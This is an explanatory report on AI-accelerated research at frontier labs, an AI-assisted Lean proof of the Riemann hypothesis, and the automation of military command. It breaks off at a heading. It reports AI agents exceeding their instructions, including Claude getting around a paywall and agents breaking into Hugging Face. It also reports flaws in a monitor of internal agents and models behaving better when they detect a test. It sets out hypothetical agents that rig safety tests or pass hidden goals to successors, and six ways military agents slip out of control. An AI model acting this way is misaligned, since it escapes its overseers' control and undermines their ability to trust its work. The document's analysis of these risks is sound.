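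Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used for that estimate. If they tend to overlook the human decisions behind a task, the figure is too high. More ratings from the same models wouldn't correct this, so people would have to rate a sample of the same work. This bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided the method stayed the same.

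If Claude's latest version failed, Anthropic could go back to an earlier one, which is a better fallback than most hospitals had during the CrowdStrike outage. Relying on people alone would be much harder, because staff would have to maintain a great deal of code that none of them wrote.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

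The main published evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so losing its models would slow the company by about 40%.

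The real loss could be larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. To get from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three.
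2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. This estimate is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

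### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check METR's central conclusion. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz accepts that the material is highly sensitive but wants Congress to see the full report (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

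Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from a list of what is slowing the company down. But the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR, which depends on Anthropic for access and has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

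An earlier report shows how much difference private access can make. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

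The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

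### Google DeepMind's different result

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

About 88% of code changes at the lab still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because AI can write every line of a change and still need an engineer to explain what the change is for. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which developers then review. A company could have nearly all its code written by AI and still make progress no faster if it is short of good ideas or computing power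 for experiments.

On 29 November The News International published a different account from Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, who called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab may have changed since it took its measurements, or the measurements may have missed an effect that people inside could see. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely. The October figures are better evidence for the period they cover, but the lab should repeat the measurements.

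The Decoder cites a Business Insider report that some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's coding tool, so a subtle fault in Claude could in principle affect code at both companies.

### When an agent helps to build its successor

An agent's mistake at an ordinary software company can damage the product, but in an AI laboratory it can also damage the tools that people would use to find the mistake. According to 金融界, the tasks Claude now helps with include processing training data, evaluating models and reviewing safety.

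Suppose an agent writes the program that scores a safety test, and the program counts any run that times out as a pass. The next model sometimes does something harmful, but only on long tasks, which usually time out. It gets a perfect score, and the company uses it in the laboratory to prepare training data and write test software for the model after that. This can happen without any person or model intending harm. METR's May review found a small, similar error in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.

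An agent with an unwanted aim would be more dangerous. Omohundro argued that almost any goal-driven system would protect its goals from modification. An agent that helped choose training data might pass its goals on to its successor, and one that wrote the tests might make them less likely to reveal those goals. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as describing a future in which rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

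So far this is a forecast. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. In May 2026 METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, largely because other evidence indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. Reassurance based on such limits weakens as models improve.

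AI agents in research laboratories sometimes exceed their instructions. The website Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to download vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

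### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one particular line. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, but no conventional paper.

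The code is in Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work by hand. An author writes each step as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and show that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). If the author wrote 2(*m* × *n*) instead, Lean would reject the step.

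A day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Its authors had checked four things:

- **The statement is right.** Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it does. Experts had vetted this one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It predates the proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it.
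- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checkers, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

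*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Rubinstein published the scripts, and other people reached the same result with other tools, so a hidden error would have had to get past all of them. Without those other checks, using Claude to check Claude's proof would be worrying.

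The check guarantees that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, but it does not show why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright. Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared and also passed Rubinstein's checks. At ten seconds a line, a person would need over 20 working years to read the original and about five weeks to read the short version. People already had good reason to believe the original proof, and the short version will help them learn from it.

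### Work that no proof checker can settle

Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a statement in Lean. A proof could show that a scoring program counts timed-out runs as failures, which would prevent the mistake in the example above, but not that the test resembles real use or that the model will behave the same way when it does not identify its situation as a test. Even measuring what models can do is becoming more difficult, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title.

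Most laboratory results are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a safety evaluation. Anthropic announced in November that its researchers, with Claude's help, had cut the time needed to purify a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. Another laboratory with the right equipment could test that claim in an afternoon, but a proposed drug or a theory of ageing could take years to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

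The longer an agent's results take to check, the more reliable the agent has to be. Suppose an agent proposes 100 results, of which ten are correct. If each check takes a minute, a scientist can find all ten in under two hours, so the agent is useful despite being wrong 90% of the time. If each check takes a week, checking them all would take nearly two years. The laboratory would probably test a few results and trust others, which is reasonable only if the agent is usually right.

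A check that is easy to run also has to be independent. Another copy of Claude can review Claude's code in minutes, but it may overlook the same mistakes. METR's assessment was much more independent, but it took 11 weeks, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the redacted evidence. The Lean check was both easy to run and independent, so mathematicians could safely accept a proof that nobody had read from beginning to end.

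AI companies can move some of their work closer to that standard. A separate team or another developer's model could write the software that scores safety tests, and the companies could plant known faults to see whether the tests find them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Using several evaluators would make the public less dependent on METR's judgement, particularly if they could publish their disagreements.

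Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf, with reservations about loss as a measure, and argues that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. An outsider with access to a model could recalculate its loss, but would find it much harder to verify that the company understands the model well enough to continue. The company may also be using that same model to help it decide whether to continue.

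## Replacing people in the military chain of command

Soldiers usually obey their officers, but they can point out that an order doesn't fit what they see on the ground, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that this limited freedom stops a corrupted order from spreading through an army, and that automation removes it. Torges wrote the essay for Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI.

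### How a bad order spreads

Each level of a military turns the order it receives into more specific ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and attack particular targets. This works because people accept the authority of the level above. If someone bribes or deceives a senior officer, the people below can still refuse to carry out that officer's orders.

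Drones have begun to replace some of those people. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed plane directs a handful of drones. The drones will not hesitate where human wingmen might have. The next step is a lead drone that receives an aim, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this from continuing up the chain of command until one person commands a fully automated force. The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few links in the chain an attacker would have to take over to control a decisive share of the force.

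Torges describes three threats:

- Outside attackers could hack a system that controls a large part of the force.
- Insiders, meaning the few people left in the chain, could use the machines to stage a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders with perfectly loyal AI would no longer need human supporters.
- Misaligned systems could make catastrophic mistakes, or use their position to take power from the government.

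### Twenty officers or one model

Suppose a bad order has to pass through 20 officers, each with a 20% chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, the order gets past all of them about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Now suppose 20 copies of one model replace the officers, and each copy has the same 20% chance of stopping the order. If the copies always make the same decision, the order gets through 80% of the time.

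Real officers do not decide independently, because they went to the same academies and read the same briefings. If a shared false briefing makes all 20 respond the same way in a tenth of cases, the order gets through about 9% of the time. If it does so in half of cases, this rises to 41%.

A well-disguised order has a similar effect. Suppose that half of bad orders look suspicious, and each officer stops these with probability 0.35, while the other half look routine, and each officer stops these with probability only 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but about 18% of bad orders now get through. Nearly all of these look routine, and an intelligent plotter would send orders of that kind.

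Copies of a model may also differ a little, because they see different data and their output is partly random, so 80% is the extreme case. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of differing judgement when everyone relies on shared models. Small Wars Journal attributes the loss of the Tornado in 2003 to one Patriot battery's identification system, and contrasts it with a future failure that would recur wherever the same AI model was running. This overstates the difference, because Patriot batteries already shared faulty software, although they did have different crews.

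How the force is organised matters as much as whether its officers decide independently. If the 20 officers command separate units and a coup needs only 15 of them, it succeeds about 80% of the time even when they decide independently, which is no better than with the single model. Independence would help if the officers were more likely to refuse. If each refused with probability 0.5, the coup would succeed 2% of the time, compared with 50% with one model.

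Officers who can refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones by mistake. If an order had to pass through 20 officers, and each wrongly stopped one good order in 100, about 18% of good orders would never arrive. Armies avoid much of this by letting officers who doubt an order ask about it before refusing, although this takes time.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in 1983 when the warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report this to his superiors. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with the autonomous-weapons expert Paul Scharre, writes that a report would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false because he had a "funny feeling" and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

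Doubting a machine's report, as Petrov did, is different from refusing a corrupt order, but he used the same freedom that Torges wants to preserve. He relied on his idea of what a first strike would look like, which the sensors did not measure. Engineers could have written that idea into the software as a rule that treats very small attacks as false alarms. The rule would have given the right answer that night, but an enemy who learned of it could have started a war with five missiles that the software would have dismissed.

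Another officer in Petrov's place might have followed the protocol. When people make the decision, the outcome depends partly on who is on shift, whereas the same program in every bunker would make the same mistake in all of them. Rodriguez may overstate how close the world came to war, since Petrov's superiors could have doubted the warning too. We also can't tell from one famous success how often human judgement prevents a disaster. Human judgement has also caused disasters, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data from their combat system and shot down an airliner they took for an attacking fighter.

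### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges thinks armies could borrow three kinds of safeguard from them:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes prove who sent an order, and engineers harden the systems that carry it.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised link can reach, and avoids a weakness that every unit shares.
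- Soundness of command is a check on the person at the top. Either more than one party has to commit the force, or units lower down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Authentication codes work well against a hacker who forges orders but not against a general who has valid codes. They might even help the general by convincing hesitant units that the order is authentic. A misaligned swarm may act without any order, so containment is more useful against it. If ten controllers each direct 100 drones, a fault in one controller affects 100 drones instead of 1,000. But if all ten run the same software, one flaw can still affect all 1,000. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused this kind of shared failure on a much larger scale.

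Torges expects commanders to support integrity and containment, because both protect their control. They have reason to resist soundness, which constrains them and usually needs their consent. American nuclear command fits this pattern. Launching a missile from a silo takes more than one officer, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's agreement.

Torges may be too optimistic about containment, which requires an army to buy and maintain several kinds of software for the same job, but armies often automate to save money. The Pentagon had only one large language model on its classified networks for over a year, although a second would have given it more control.

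Designing machines to refuse orders is also hard. An army could build drones that will not attack targets inside its own country unless two branches of government approve. This rule would be a serious obstacle to a coup, and engineers could test it. But an invading army might exploit the rule by feeding the drones false coordinates or by crossing the border before the second approval arrived.

### Language models in simulated crises

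Torges assumes for much of the argument that the machines are perfectly loyal. Language models have tendencies of their own, which researchers have studied by having the models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight agents ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The researchers compared five models, using the same model for all eight agents in each run. The agents chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, in three scenarios: one neutral, one that began after an invasion and one that began after a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were sudden and hard to predict. Most did so even in the neutral scenario, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

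Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
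2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program replaced nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones with a probability of 5–15%. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

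At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for battlefield use) in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Strategic nuclear war, the highest level, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to strategic nuclear war. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

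Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight matches. In one of these games it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into a full nuclear exchange. An army that had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have found it almost too peaceful.

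### What a crisis game can show

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding would usually have lost territory, so it is less surprising that no model conceded. Payne also told some players in their instructions that their chance might not come again, and described one leader as a gambler. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three that played.

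No people played the same game, so we cannot tell how many would have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the test is run. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. It also cites a finding that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

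Comparisons between conditions seem to be more reliable than the rates themselves. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games with four models that differed widely in how readily they went to war. Having several rival powers made war more likely with all four, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 30 for Claude Sonnet. A game can therefore show what makes a model more likely to go to war, and that the model is capable of a certain behaviour, but not how likely that behaviour would be in a real crisis.

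Payne points out that nobody is proposing to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders would lose office for suggesting it and that authoritarian ones are even less willing to give up such power. This is persuasive about the launch decision but less so about relying on AI for advice. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who come to rely on an agent may carry out its proposals with so little thought that the agent is effectively in charge. For example, a tired staff that asks a model for options at 3 a.m. may receive 30, in an order set by the model.

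### Six ways to lose control of military agents

People can lose control of an agent even when everyone in the chain of command is honest and competent. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways this can happen and describes an invented mission in which eight drones watch a disputed river crossing. An enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target. The examples of correction absorption and belief resistance below come from that mission, and the other examples apply Sahoo's definitions to the same drones.

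1. Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. A drone with orders to "secure the crossing" treats a ferry full of civilians as an intruder.
2. Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, and one acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.
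3. Belief resistance: the agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement. Three drones become confident about a target that the commander has not accepted, and the one with the most false evidence is the hardest to redirect.
4. Commitment irreversibility: small actions, each with permission, add up to something that nobody can undo. The drones edge closer to the far bank until the enemy opens fire.
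5. State divergence: the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date. The commander orders a drone to hold a position that it left 20 minutes ago.
6. Cascade severance: the agents' reactions to each other cut people off from the whole group. One hacked drone behaves oddly, its neighbours become less willing to accept corrections, and this makes them look hacked too.

Sahoo proposes measuring each kind of control continuously on a scale from 0 to 1 and acting on the lowest figure. In the example, the six figures at the worst moment are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The lowest is below 0.6, so the system restricts the drones to reversible actions. Acting on the average, 0.78, would have led only to closer monitoring. Using the minimum is sensible, since a commander whose corrections have no effect gains little from up-to-date position reports. But the figures are invented, and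 it would be hard to measure in combat how far an agent's understanding of an order differs from the commander's.

The score also counts disagreement with the operator as a loss of control. If an agent correctly concluded that its commander was acting on false intelligence, its score would fall and it could lose some of its tools. However, an agent free to resist a bad commander could also resist a good one if it were faulty. To address this, Sahoo requires agents to obey explicit overrides unless these would break safety limits fixed in advance, which is close to Torges's idea of refusal on narrow grounds. Both approaches need someone to write a short list of forbidden acts beforehand, and Petrov's doubt about five missiles would have been hard to put on such a list.

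### The case for empowered military AI

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think the United States has to develop AI that makes lethal decisions independently, which they call empowered military AI. In the last of three essays on the subject, Hill and Gerras (2024) warn against confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". They give three reasons to expect such systems to arrive:

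- Human biology limits human judgement. People tire, forget and get emotional.
- Future battles will be too fast and complex for people to approve each decision. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."
- Russia and China have strong motives to build these systems, including shrinking working-age populations and fear of the United States.

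They want an empowered system to beat the best human experts in rigorous tests that simulate complex, uncertain battles before armies rely on it. If it still can't do so after decades of honest effort and hundreds of billions of dollars, they think the country should stop paying for it. They doubt that arms control can prevent these weapons, but think it could prevent a destabilising arms race if the United States negotiates from strength. In an earlier essay, they raised the possibility that an AI programmed to minimise human risk would decide more compassionately than a leader advised by AI.

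Hill and Gerras's point about speed is strongest for missile defence, where Patriot crews had a minute or less. It is weaker for planned attacks, where the attacker often sets the pace, although War on the Rocks reports that Project Maven puts its targeting rate at up to 5,000 a day. Hill and Gerras are right that a person who only approves decisions is a poor safeguard. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) makes the same criticism, for much the same reasons as Bainbridge. But giving people more of the work could also address this problem.

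*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) accepts that advanced AI could push war beyond the speed of human thought, and concludes that the commander's intent, stated beforehand, will become decisive. It would then matter greatly that the agent understands this intent correctly, which is the first item on Sahoo's list. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a newer commentary from the War College's press, moves away from judging AI by its reliability alone and towards judging how well it fits into a team with people.

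One of Hill and Gerras's arguments supports Torges more than it supports them. They write that authoritarian regimes fear their own soldiers and will want machines that cannot challenge the regime. They present this as a reason to expect competition, but it also describes the insider threat, and a democracy that adopted such machines would face the same danger. Hill and Gerras's test would not detect this danger, because a system can beat every human expert in a simulated battle and still obey an order to arrest the legislature. A test that could detect it would have to include illegal orders from a genuine commander, and the commander's own organisation would probably run that test.

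If machines made better command decisions than officers, armies would also come to depend on them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that command intuition develops through practice, and that automation bias erodes it. If an army let machines make these decisions for ten years, its new colonels would have little experience of making them, and it could not hire experienced colonels from elsewhere.

### Drone wingmen and the Autonomous Warfare Command

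Armed forces are still far from the fully automated chain of command that Torges fears. In the wingman arrangement, a person in the crewed aircraft still directs the drones, which replace people only at the lowest level. The terms are also vague. Breaking Defense (2026) describes American military AI as "inchoate". It uses "in the loop" for people who approve each significant action and "on the loop" for people who watch and may intervene. The same article mentions a request of almost $55 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, so the Pentagon may acquire these machines before the terms are clearly defined.

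On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

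*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, that gives the command's timetable. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers.

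A single headquarters could avoid creating a single point of failure by requiring the services to use different control software and separate codes, which would be containment in Torges's sense. But it could also buy one system for everyone, which would probably be cheaper and would let the drones work together more easily. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about scale, cost and combat power, and leaves both options open.

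A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which could make safeguards a condition of its approval. The memo sets a 31 December deadline for consulting Congress about the command's powers. It adds that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the work could begin before Congress agrees to any limits.

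## Assessing agents and dependence before deployment

An autonomous weapon must pass the checks in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, before the planned Autonomous Warfare Command can send it into battle. These checks are a form of pre-deployment assessment, the testing and analysis done before real use to decide whether and how people may rely on a system. They cover in detail whether a weapon will do what its commanders want, but barely address whether the commanders could manage without it.

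### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The first version of the directive dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare points out, and only determines which ones get extra scrutiny. The process has five steps:

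1. **Sorting.** Officials decide whether the weapon needs a senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not. Nor do weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles.
2. **First senior review.** Before formal development, three senior officials (the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must be able to keep each attack within the time and area that its commanders intend, and otherwise break off or ask an operator.
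3. **Testing.** The armed service that owns the weapon tests it in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and looks for behaviour that nobody expected.
4. **Second senior review.** Before the weapon goes into operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the three officials check seven points.
5. **Monitoring.** The service watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. A substantially different version needs both reviews again.

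Three of the seven points concern the people who will use the weapon. They must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", their training must cover the weapon's limits, and they must have controls they can understand and use to switch it off. Two concern the machine, which must be protected against tampering and hacking, and whose tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. The last two are a legal review and consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

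The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate, leaving the thresholds to officials. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Breaking Defense.

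Most of the military systems in the earlier cases would not need one either. When Patriot protects a base from missiles, it fits the exemption for supervised defence, although the Army would still have to test it. A person approves each target in Maven, so it is semi-autonomous at most. The directive excludes cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover Kott's network-defence agent or Claude.

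CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software and links that take a target from detection to attack should count as a weapon system in their own right. The strike on Minab supports this view, because the error was in the choice of target, not in the missile.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 text on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to complete it and required annual reviews after that. In July Just Security described the update as still pending and noted that people were using competing definitions of "autonomous weapon". No new version seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, though the Pentagon could have replaced it without publishing the new version.

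The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. This requirement is reasonable after the dispute over Claude, but it protects only the supply of machines and does not preserve people's ability to work without them.

Congress may go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's reviews into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require fail-safes that let people take manual control, and a central record of failures and near misses. A separate provision would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Of these American rules, that provision comes closest to an assessment of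 dependence.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A law would at least be harder to undo than the directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

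Much of the directive relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. The office also decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate draft would make it responsible for making sure autonomous weapons work as expected.

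The armed services still run most of the tests themselves, but the cuts weaken the independent check on those tests. An office with half the staff has less time to follow up findings such as the misidentification fault in Patriot that the Army left uncorrected. There is little public evidence of how the cuts have affected particular weapons, and clear evidence may not emerge until one of them fails.

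### Why adaptive agents are hard to test

A test covers only a few of the situations a system will meet. Engineers who write a system's rules by hand can often work out which situations matter. This is much harder with machine learning, because learned systems respond to countless features of their surroundings, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a friendly aircraft nearby, can combine in more than a million ways, and thirty can combine in more than a billion.

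A goal-driven agent may also meet its aim in a way that the testers never considered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A language model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

An agent that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed review. The directive requires new reviews for a weapon whose algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, but it is unclear when a weapon that changes a little every day reaches that point. Quick reprogramming creates a similar problem. Requiring it is sensible because enemies will look for weaknesses that engineers will need to fix, but each fix produces a weapon that nobody has fully tested.

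### Why 30,000 trials may not be enough

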